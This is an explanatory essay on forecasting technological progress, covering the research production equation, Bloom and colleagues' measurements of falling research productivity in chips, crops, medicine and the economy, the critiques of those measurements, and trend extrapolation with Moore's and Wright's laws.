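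The next forecast depends heavily on how many of the problems are within reach of AI. If all 100 of the most-discussed problems had the same 32% chance of being solved in any six-month period, 32 would be solved in the first six months and about 22 of the remaining 68 in the next six. Suppose instead that only 40 were within reach of AI, each with an 80% chance, and that the other 60 kept their old half-life of 117 years. Again, 32 would be solved in the first six months, but only eight problems within reach would remain, and about seven problems would be solved in the next six months.

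The lower forecast assumes that the models stay as they are. OpenAI's October release included its model's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Just over six weeks later, Alpöge had the full proof, using a different company's model.

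## An equation that turns research effort into progress

Batteries and computer programs, unlike proofs, have a level of performance that engineers can measure during development. A forecaster can use a research production equation to predict when performance will reach a target. The equation gives the speed of progress from the number of researchers and the level of performance they have already reached.

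### The terms of the equation

Let $A$ be the level a technology has reached, such as the speed of a program that does a fixed calculation, and let $R$ be the number of people trying to improve it. If every researcher added the same amount of speed each year, the yearly rise in $A$ would be

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R$$

where the constant $\theta$ is the amount that one researcher adds. Real research is less simple. Twice as many people rarely get twice as much done, and the level already reached can make the next improvement easier or harder. The full equation has an exponent for each of these effects:

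$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{1-\beta}\,R^{\lambda}$$

The parallelisation exponent, $\lambda$, determines how much more gets done when more people work at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the effective research effort. If it is 0.75, doubling the staff multiplies effective effort by $2^{0.75}$, or about 1.68.

The difficulty exponent, $\beta$, is easier to understand after dividing both sides by $A$, which turns the left side into percentage growth:

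$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\theta R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, a team that makes the program 3% faster each year can keep doing so indefinitely. If $\beta$ is 1, the same team adds the same amount of speed each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If $\beta$ is above 1, the amount added also shrinks. Once the program is twice as fast, the team's annual percentage improvement has halved if $\beta$ is 1 and fallen to an eighth of its initial value if $\beta$ is 3.

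Economists developed the equation to explain the growth of whole economies. They use $A$ for total factor productivity, roughly how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Paul Romer's 1990 model had $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. He assumed that researchers become more productive in proportion to the stock of existing designs, so a constant number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a constant rate. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of these models, quotes Romer's remark that exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result".

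In Romer's model, five times as many researchers should produce five times the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. He noted, in a passage reproduced in *Draft for comment*, that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by 1987, with no comparable rise in economic growth. He therefore let the exponents take other values.

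### Steady growth

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate $n$. The top of the fraction, $R^{\lambda}$, then grows at $\lambda n$. If the technology improves at a rate $g$, the bottom, $A^{\beta}$, grows at $\beta g$. Percentage growth stays constant only when the two rates are equal, which means

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,n$$

A technology improving faster than this rate slows down, because difficulty rises faster than effective effort, and one improving more slowly speeds up. The rate doesn't depend on the constant $\theta$, so a field with better researchers will be further ahead at any given time but won't grow faster in the long run. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) draws the same conclusion for whole economies, where the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population for ever.

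Research productivity falls throughout this path. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that it had fallen in many industries. But progress doesn't slow, because the growing number of researchers makes up for the fall in productivity. If that number stopped growing, percentage growth would decline towards zero.

### A target ten times the present level

Take a field with $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 1$, whose workforce grows by 4% a year. Its steady growth rate is 3%. If the milestone is a program that runs ten times as fast as today's, the wait is

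$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{0.03} \approx 77 \text{ years}$$

Now suppose that a government doubles the workforce overnight and that it keeps growing by 4% a year from its new size. Effective effort is then 1.68 times what it would have been, and the program's growth rate jumps from 3% to 5%. As the program gets faster, further percentage improvements get harder, and about half of the extra growth is gone after 16 years. The program reaches ten times its present speed when

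$$1 + 2^{0.75}\left(e^{0.03t} - 1\right) = 10$$

which gives about 62 years. Doubling the workforce has cut the wait by a fifth, not by half.

This is partly because effective effort rose by only 68%, and partly because a growing field does most of its work late. With $\beta = 1$, reaching the target takes a fixed total of effective effort, and the original field would have done half of it in the last 20 of its 77 years. The larger field does 1.68 times as much work each year, so it reaches the target when the original field would have done 59% of the work (1 divided by 1.68), which is in year 62.

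Other changes to the workforce have very different effects:

| Workforce from now on | Years until the program is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| Grows by 4% a year | 77 |
| Doubles at once, then grows by 4% a year | 62 |
| Grows by 8% a year | 49 |
| Stays at its present size | 300 |

Doubling the workforce once brings a target in this field forward by at most about 17 years, however distant the target is. In the long run, the doubling makes the program 1.68 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and the field would make the same gain in about 17 years at its usual 3% a year. For a distant target, how fast the workforce will grow therefore matters more than how large it is now.

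### Why twice the researchers do less than twice the work

One reason is duplication. If 100 teams each independently pick one of 100 equally useful improvements at random, and all succeed within a year, some will pick the same one, and the field will end up with only about 63 different improvements. With 200 teams, it will get about 87. Doubling the effort therefore produces 37% more improvements, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.45.

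The loss depends on how many promising improvements there are to find. If the 200 teams had 200 improvements to choose from, they would make about 127, twice as many as before, and $\lambda$ would be 1. Extra researchers therefore add most in a field where the number of promising improvements grows with the number of researchers.

Coordination also takes time. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers, and many more pairs of people may need to talk to each other. A team of ten has 45 possible pairs, and a team of twenty has 190. Brooks's law is about a single project near its deadline, though. Separate teams in a field rarely need to agree on anything, so they lose much less time to coordination.

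Some steps have to happen in order, however many people are available. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, and nobody can design the next drug from its results until it ends. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the equivalent problem for machines with several processors in 1967. If a share $s$ of a job can't be split up, then $N$ workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

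$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

When $s$ is 10%, two workers are 1.8 times as fast as one, ten are 5.3 times as fast and a hundred are 9.2 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make the work more than ten times as fast. Going from one worker to two corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.86, but going from 100 to 200 corresponds to only 0.06.

A constant $\lambda$ is therefore an approximation that works best for modest changes in staff. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a hundredfold increase in researchers gives 32 times the effective effort. That is about three times the maximum under Amdahl's law if a tenth of the work must be done sequentially.

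Researchers in large fields may also be slower to notice new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The correlation between the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the ranking in the next was about 0.25 when the field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed. By Chu and Evans's measure, 49% of papers drew attention away from the work they built on in a field with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in a field with 100,000.

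They suggest that researchers with too much to read fall back on papers everyone knows, and that new ideas arriving too quickly crowd each other out. If so, $\lambda$ gets smaller as a field grows. Large fields also tend to be older. Allowing for the passage of time did not remove the link with size, but other causes remain possible. A more serious difficulty is that citations are not the same as progress. Biologists may cite the same laboratory method for decades while making discoveries with it, so we cannot convert a correlation of 0.74 into a value of $\lambda$.

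### Why further improvements get harder

Progress can get harder even if researchers stay just as capable and never duplicate each other's work. In Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), researchers draw ideas at random from a fixed pool of undiscovered techniques, and an idea counts only if it is better than every earlier one.

The first idea is always the best so far, and the second has an even chance of beating it. The $n$th idea has a $1/n$ chance of being a new best, because each of the $n$ ideas is equally likely to be the best of them. The expected number of new bests after $n$ ideas is therefore

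$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

This comes to about 5 new bests after 100 ideas, 7.5 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000. A team that has ten ideas a year will wait longer and longer between new bests. To keep them coming at a steady rate, the total number of ideas has to grow by a constant percentage each year, and in the long run that takes a growing number of researchers.

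So far, it makes no difference how good and bad ideas are distributed in the pool. To get from new bests to the level of the technology, Kortum also needed each new best to be, on average, the same percentage improvement on the last. He proved that this happens only if the chance that an idea is better than $q$ falls as a power of $q$:

$$\Pr(\text{quality} > q) = q^{-\beta}$$

The best of $K$ ideas is then typically proportional to $K^{1/\beta}$. Reaching a level $A$ therefore takes a number of ideas proportional to $A^{\beta}$, and percentage growth is proportional to $R/A^{\beta}$. This is the research production equation with $\lambda = 1$, and $\beta$ measures how rare the better ideas are. Ideas that are twice as good are half as common if $\beta$ is 1, and an eighth as common if $\beta$ is 3.

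Assuming that the pool never changes is pessimistic, because researchers learn where to look. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on the model, describes a later version, Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), in which the pool improves as people do more research. In an extreme case the note also works through, the worst idea in the pool always keeps pace with the best technique in use. A constant number of researchers can then sustain constant growth, which is Romer's assumption that $\beta$ is 0. So the value of $\beta$ depends on whether researchers use up good ideas faster than their discoveries lead to new ones. Breakthroughs still get harder to find in Kortum's version, which he built to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

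### Why the two exponents are hard to separate

In steady growth, $\lambda/\beta$ equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, which makes the ratio easy to estimate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a review of methods for Epoch AI, reports that from 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. The ratio is therefore about 0.27.

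The same division can't give either exponent separately. Measuring $\lambda$ requires data in which research effort changes while the level of the technology stays about the same, and measuring $\beta$ requires the reverse. When both rise smoothly together, a high $\lambda$ with a high $\beta$ fits the data just as well as a low $\lambda$ with a low $\beta$. In the American data, the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly figures are therefore worth only about three independent observations for telling the exponents apart.

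This matters little if research effort keeps growing as it always has, but it matters a great deal if effort suddenly jumps. All three fields below have had 4% growth in researchers and 3% growth in the technology, and all three would take 77 years to reach ten times their present level if nothing changed:

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Years if the workforce doubles at once | Years if it rises a hundredfold at once |
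|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 67 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 62 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 61 | 5 |

For a doubling, the forecasts differ by only six years. For a hundredfold rise, which could happen if AI systems took over much of the research, the longest wait is more than five times the shortest. A forecaster with a perfect record of smooth past growth could still be unable to choose between the forecasts.

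### What the estimates look like

When there are plenty of data, Erdil and colleagues add random variation to the equation and look for the exponents that make the actual history most probable. When they have only one average growth rate for a field, they start from a wide range of plausible exponents and narrow it using that figure. Their central estimates are these:

| Field | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $\lambda/\beta$ | Ratio from dividing growth rates |
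|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1.33 | 5.42 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2.14 | 0.65 | 3.54 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 1.51 |

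In the last four rows each number is a separate median, so the first two columns don't divide exactly to give the third.

Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers record how many tests of proposed changes they run each day, and that number has varied enough to estimate the exponents separately. The estimate of $\lambda$ has a standard error of only 0.08. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives a ratio of 2.4, about three times the fitted ratio. If the fit is right, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency, and progress will slow. The equation would not have predicted the program's largest single jump, which came in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

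The American estimates are much less precise, with standard errors of 0.82 for $\lambda$ and 2.51 for $\beta$. The data can't rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. Few people would believe that, and it is more likely that the figures for research effort are too smooth to reveal its effect or don't count the right work. Bloom and colleagues assumed that $\lambda$ was 1 and obtained a $\beta$ of 3.1. If $\lambda$ were 0.75, the same growth rates would imply a $\beta$ of about 2.3.

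Values of $\lambda$ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. The software estimates are poor evidence for this, because each comes from a single average growth rate. For computer vision, the 90% range is 0.3 to 6.0 for $\lambda$ and 0.8 to 2.4 for $\lambda/\beta$. Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which suggests a $\lambda$ below 1. The ratio matters especially for AI software, because progress can feed on itself if the software does the research and $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

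The value of $\beta$ depends on what $A$ measures, so forecasters need to check this before using one technology's $\beta$ for another. Assuming that $\lambda$ is 1, Jones gives a $\beta$ of about 3 for the American economy but only 0.2 for the number of transistors on a chip. Chips still needed faster growth in research effort, because transistor numbers grew by 35% a year. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, that takes 7% more effort every year, while the economy's 1.4% growth with a $\beta$ of 3 takes about 4% more.

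Fast progress may also attract research effort instead of resulting from it, because companies hire more researchers when a field looks promising. Economists normally deal with this by looking for something that changed the amount of research but had no other effect on progress, such as an unrelated budget cut. Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable example for Stockfish.

A forecaster must also decide whose work to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light in their study because economists have an excellent record of it. They gave up because research on things such as electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had lowered the price, and they did not know how to count all the relevant researchers.

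## Historical measurements of research productivity

A field's researchers are easier to count when a few specialised companies and public funders pay for most of the work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues looked for such fields and measured research productivity for computer chips, four crops and several areas of medicine. They also measured it for individual firms and the whole US economy. Productivity fell in almost every case, often by half within about ten years. Some of the figures depend heavily on what the economists chose to count, and critics have questioned whether percentage growth is the right measure of progress.

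### Counting researchers by their budgets

Companies rarely publish how many people work on a particular technology, but many publish what they spend on research. Bloom and colleagues divided that spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. As the OECD explains, this gives the number of scientists a field could employ if it spent its whole research budget on their salaries. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when that average income is $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs only 60 people and spends the rest on equipment.

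The economists call this the "effective number of researchers", but they don't adjust it for duplicated work. If doubling the number of researchers increases the work done by only 68%, as in the earlier examples, the falls in productivity are smaller. For chips, the fall is ninefold instead of 18-fold.

Dividing research spending by average pay makes some allowance for talent, because a field that expands by hiring weaker researchers at lower salaries adds less to its spending than to its headcount. But the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to university. If so, pay for a given level of ability has risen faster than average pay, and the method exaggerates the growth in effort. To test this, *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculations with pay rising one percentage point a year faster. This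 reduces the yearly fall in productivity by about one point, for example from 6.8% to 5.8% for chips.

### Computer chips

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a processor chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. To measure the effort behind this, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do a lot of unrelated research, so the economists used the share of each one's patents that were for semiconductors to estimate how much of its spending was relevant.

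Research effort on increasing the number of transistors on a chip was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. The number of transistors was still growing at the same rate, so each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to that rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The estimate that research effort rose by a factor of 18 depends on which companies' budgets are counted, and how much of each. Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's total in 1970 to 8% in 2010, yet the main estimate includes all of Intel's research. Scaling down each company's budget by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors reduces the factor to 8, while a broader count gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects Intel's own growth. A January 2017 draft by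 Bloom and colleagues gave a main estimate of 75. Effort rose a great deal on every count, but the estimate of 18 is imprecise.

### Crops

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the measure of progress was percentage growth in the average American yield per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The measure of effort was public and private spending on better seeds, either alone or together with research on protecting crops from weeds and pests. From 1969 to 2009, effort and productivity changed by these factors:

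| Crop | Effort, seeds only | Productivity, seeds only | Effort, with crop protection | Productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | × 23 | ÷ 52 | × 5.3 | ÷ 12 |
| Soybeans | × 23 | ÷ 19 | × 7.3 | ÷ 5.8 |
| Cotton | × 11 | ÷ 3.8 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Wheat | × 6.1 | ÷ 12 | × 2.0 | ÷ 3.8 |

Productivity in corn research fell by more than effort rose because growth in corn yields also slowed. Growth in cotton yields sped up, and on the wider count of research effort, which includes work on pesticides, cotton is the one clear exception to the general decline. The wider count is probably fairer because pesticides raise yields, and it makes the fall for corn less than a quarter as large.

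### Medicine

Bloom and colleagues first measured progress by the number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year, so a steady number of approvals, rather than a steady percentage growth rate, counted as constant progress. Approvals showed very little trend between 1970 and 2015, while research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014.

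A simple count gives a drug that helps a few patients slightly as much weight as one that saves thousands of lives. The economists therefore also estimated the years of life that medicine had gained from falling death rates. Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each of these deaths costs ten years of life on average, and the disease's death rate falls by 4%. The average person then gains 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years. For effort, they counted either all scientific papers about the disease or only papers about clinical trials:

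| Disease | All papers | Years saved per paper | Trial papers | Years saved per trial paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | × 3.5 | ÷ 1.2 | × 14 | ÷ 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | × 5.9 | ÷ 8.2 | × 16 | ÷ 23 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | × 5.1 | ÷ 5.3 | × 24 | ÷ 25 |

Papers are a crude measure of research effort, because scientists may have started publishing more of them for the same amount of work. Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. Each clinical trial paper was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. A forecaster who extended the previous ten years' trend in 1985 would have expected productivity to keep rising.

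### Firms and the whole economy

These fields might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded American companies. They compared each company's research spending with the growth of its sales, market value, workforce or sales per worker. In the 469 companies with three decades of usable sales data, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 on average and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, or about 11% a year. Research productivity rose in only 12% of these companies.

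This is the weakest evidence, because a company's sales can slow for many reasons unrelated to research, such as running out of new customers. The main sample also leaves out companies whose sales shrank. When the economists included them and treated any growth below 1% as 1%, the fall was only slightly smaller, at a factor of 7.9.

For the US economy, progress meant growth in total factor productivity, and effort meant investment in "intellectual property products", mostly research and development but also software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, an average of 5.1% a year. Slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two of this fall, and the rise in effort accounts for the rest.

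The national figure could be misleading on its own. If an economy has twice as many researchers but also twice as many kinds of product to improve, each product has the same number of researchers as before and shouldn't be expected to improve faster. The chip and crop figures avoid this problem because they show that effort rose steeply even on a single kind of product.

Those cases could mislead in the opposite way. Researchers might be running out of improvements to every existing technology while inventing new ones, such as the transistors that replaced vacuum tubes, as easily as before. Economy-wide growth would then have sped up as the number of researchers rose. It didn't, so the two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than separately.

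### How progress can stay steady

Chips kept improving at a steady rate because rising effort made up for falling productivity, as in the equation's case of steady growth. Bloom and colleagues calculate that, for the whole economy, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Productivity can fall quickly in a field because its research effort is growing quickly. It fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though chips have a much lower difficulty exponent, because chip researchers made far more improvements. Companies kept paying for these improvements because better chips were useful in so many other products.

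The short essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that economic growth has mostly accelerated over the long run, so people's ability to find ideas must generally have grown faster than the difficulty of finding them.

### Is percentage growth the right measure?

The most detailed criticism is Guzey, Rischel and colleagues' *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). They imagine a constant number of researchers working on wheat. In 1970 the yield is 100 bushels an acre and growing by 3% a year, or three bushels. By 2010 growth has slowed to 2% a year, but the yield is so much higher that 2% is 5.4 bushels. Research productivity has fallen by a third if growth is measured in percentages, but risen by 80% if it is measured in bushels.

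The choice of measure matters even more for chips. If progress means the number of transistors added each year, productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of falling 18-fold. Guzey and colleagues also object that the economists used different measures in different fields. The economists switched from percentages to years of life for medicine, because life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line, but kept percentages for crops, although yields had risen in a straight line too. Choosing the measure that makes past progress look constant guarantees that productivity will appear to fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

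In a September 2021 reply, which the critics published with their essay, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said that their claim was about exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage. They argued that if even straight-line growth takes exponentially more research, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

The reply is sound, but it defends a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. For forecasting, the choice of unit matters less than either side's argument might imply. A forecaster estimating when wheat will yield 300 bushels an acre can use a falling percentage growth rate or a rising annual gain in bushels, and will get the same date if both fit the same record and are extended consistently. A fall in the percentage rate does not prove that researchers are achieving less each year.

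The criticism of total factor productivity is harder to answer. US productivity by this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's figure was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Free services such as Wikipedia barely register in the statistics, and may even lower them by replacing products people used to pay for. The economists' reply doesn't discuss these examples. In the paper, they accept that the figures include more than innovation, but argue that reasonable corrections wouldn't change the basic result. They may be right about the direction of the change, but the 41-fold figure is a poor guide to how much harder any particular technical goal has become.

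In a hypothetical exercise, Guzey and colleagues also tried to explain away the 18-fold figure for chips. They started from the lower estimate of 8 and halved it, on the assumption that half of the remaining semiconductor research was about other things, such as solar cells. They then divided by four in case the most talented engineers had left for software companies, and by two again in case ageing companies had become slow and bureaucratic. These adjustments would mean that chip improvements became twice as easy to find. However, they say it is extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

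Only the reduction to 8 comes from data on the companies' research. The last step also doesn't help a forecaster, because if bureaucracy makes researchers half as productive, the milestone will still arrive later.

### Do firms have fewer ideas, or get less growth from them?

Bloom and colleagues inferred the flow of ideas from growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas separately by counting patents. They matched US patents to census records of all private American companies with employees, from 1977 to 2021, and asked whether research still led to patents and whether patents still led to growth.

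Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among listed companies, which most earlier studies used, but those companies' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%. Counts that gave extra weight to influential patents rose in both groups. A company that increased its research spending by 10% got about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end.

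Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken. But growth in sales per worker from other sources declined, especially after 2002, possibly because companies now learn less from each other's ideas.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion for American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. The effect of research spending on a company's productivity rose sharply, but so did technological rivalry, and research went out of date faster. If a company's new product mainly replaces a rival's recent one, research can be profitable for each company while adding little to the economy.

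These findings weaken the case for using national economic growth to measure how hard research has become. They cast much less doubt on the chip figures, which compare effort with a technical quantity. Patents are an imperfect measure too, since many ideas are never patented, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis also links a company's growth to the percentage increase in its patent stock, so a company with 100 patents needs ten more for a 10% increase, while a company with 1,000 needs a hundred. Companies could therefore be producing more patents per dollar than ever and still find it harder to keep growing at the same rate.

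### The burden of knowledge and other causes

New researchers have to learn what earlier ones discovered before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) called this the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers can either study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest. His paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) reported signs of both in American patents. Each decade, inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17%.

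By a rough calculation, this might explain about a third of the 5.1% yearly fall in research productivity for the US economy. Each decade, researchers lose 0.6 years of a 40-year career, or 1.5% of their working life. If each team member spends as much time on a patent as before, larger teams add 17% per decade to the labour behind it. Together these come to a little under 2% a year. The estimate assumes that a typical patent represents as much progress as it used to, which is hard to check.

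Kortum's model, in which an idea counts only if it beats every earlier one, suggests another cause. New drugs are a good example, because they compete with old medicines that stay effective and get cheaper when their patents expire. In 2012 the drug researcher Jack Scannell and his colleagues called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, a phrase that *Draft for comment* repeats. Making a hit would be much harder if every new song had to be better than the Beatles and people never tired of the old ones.

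Other proposed causes relate more to how people organise research. Drug companies may increasingly repeat each other's failures, an explanation that Bloom and colleagues credit to Akcigit and Liu. Large companies may also be doing more research to protect their market position than to improve their products. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, in which average productivity falls temporarily because a growing share of workers goes into research, including people less suited to it.

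Forecasts depend on why productivity fell. If it fell because people need longer to learn a field, it might recover once AI systems that have already absorbed the literature do the research. If it fell because the best improvements are gone, AI systems will face the same difficulty. Forecasters can't distinguish between these explanations using the historical rates.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

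Some researchers have used citations to look for signs of the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests it replaced that work. It scores close to −1 if later papers cite both. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined, and the average for patents fell by roughly 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010.

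Part of this fall comes from errors in the data. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, pointed out that a paper or patent with no recorded references scores 1 once anyone cites it, because the database lists no references that later work could cite alongside it. Most of these papers and patents did have references, but the databases had failed to record them. Such gaps were more common for older work, so the average score fell as the records improved. A plotting error also left these entries out of a chart where readers might have noticed them.

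Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to these entries. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains without them. The size of any real decline is still disputed, and the original figure of more than 90% is unreliable.

Even a correct score would share the weakness of Chu and Evans's figures, because citations do not measure progress. The 2023 paper also found that the *number* of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. If that finding still holds after the corrections, it resembles the pattern for new drugs, where much more effort led to about the same number of results.

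### When effort stops growing

A forecaster who extrapolates past progress usually assumes, perhaps without noticing, that research effort will keep growing as it did before.

Suppose a field has improved by a steady $g$ a year while its research productivity fell at a rate of $d$ a year. If improvements getting harder caused the whole fall, and effort now stays constant, the research production equation gives a growth rate after $t$ years of

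$$\frac{g}{1+dt}$$

Growth halves after $1/d$ years. At the measured rates, that is about 15 years for chips and 20 for the US economy. Growth takes longer to halve than productivity did in the past, because difficulty rises more slowly when progress slows.

For chips, holding research effort constant would delay distant targets much more than near ones. If the number of transistors grows 35% a year, a tenfold rise takes 6.6 years, compared with 8.3 years under constant research effort. A thousandfold rise takes 20 years at that growth rate, but would take 42 with constant effort. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate future research budgets carefully only when the target is distant.

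The measured rates vary too much for any one of them to serve as a general rule. Productivity fell by 9.9% a year in corn research on the narrow count, by 3.5% for new drugs, and by 0.6% for all cancers when measured per paper. In cotton research, it rose by 1.3% a year on the wider count. Forecasters in a field without its own measurements should try a wide range of rates and see how much the forecast date changes.

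Forecasters who borrow a rate of productivity decline from another field should check how fast research effort was growing there. The number of chip researchers grew by about 7% a year. If it had grown by only 2%, the same equation implies that productivity would eventually have fallen by about 2% a year instead of 7%, and transistor numbers would have grown by about 10% a year instead of 35%.

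## Extrapolating a technology's trend to a target

A forecaster can also plot a technology's past cost or performance, extend the line, and read off the year it crosses the target. This requires only one series of measurements and leaves research effort out of the calculation. But it works only if whatever drove the past trend, such as the growing research effort behind computer chips, continues.

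### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and they extend other measures in the same way, including the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. If the cost today is $p_0$ and it falls at a rate $g$, then the cost after $t$ years is

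$$p_t = p_0\,e^{-gt}$$

and it reaches a target $p^*$ after $\ln(p_0/p^*)/g$ years.

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936. He found that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage every time the total number ever built doubled. If $Q$ is cumulative production and $Q_0$ is its level today, Wright's law is

$$p = p_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-w}$$

With $w = 0.32$, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster also has to predict how fast production will grow. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate $r$, cost falls at the rate $g = wr$, and the two laws give the same forecast.

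Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose the exponent $w$ in Wright's law is 0.32 and cumulative production has been growing by 10% a year, so cost has been falling by 3.2% a year. Both laws then predict that cost will halve in about 22 years. If subsidies raise the growth of cumulative production to 30% a year, Wright's law predicts a halving in about seven years, while Moore's law still predicts 22.

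Wright's forecast is right only if producing more of something causes its cost to fall. The cause may run the other way, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) left that question open in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They also cite evidence that some technologies improved a great deal before anyone had produced much of them.

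### Testing the laws on known costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its predictions with the later costs. Wright's law predicted costs most accurately, followed closely by Moore's law. The two performed similarly because cumulative production had grown at a roughly steady rate for almost every technology, which made their forecasts nearly the same.

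A formula that combined both laws fitted past costs well but predicted later ones so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. With so few years of data, an extra exponent mostly fits random variation.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. For example, the researchers used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. Their forecast for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

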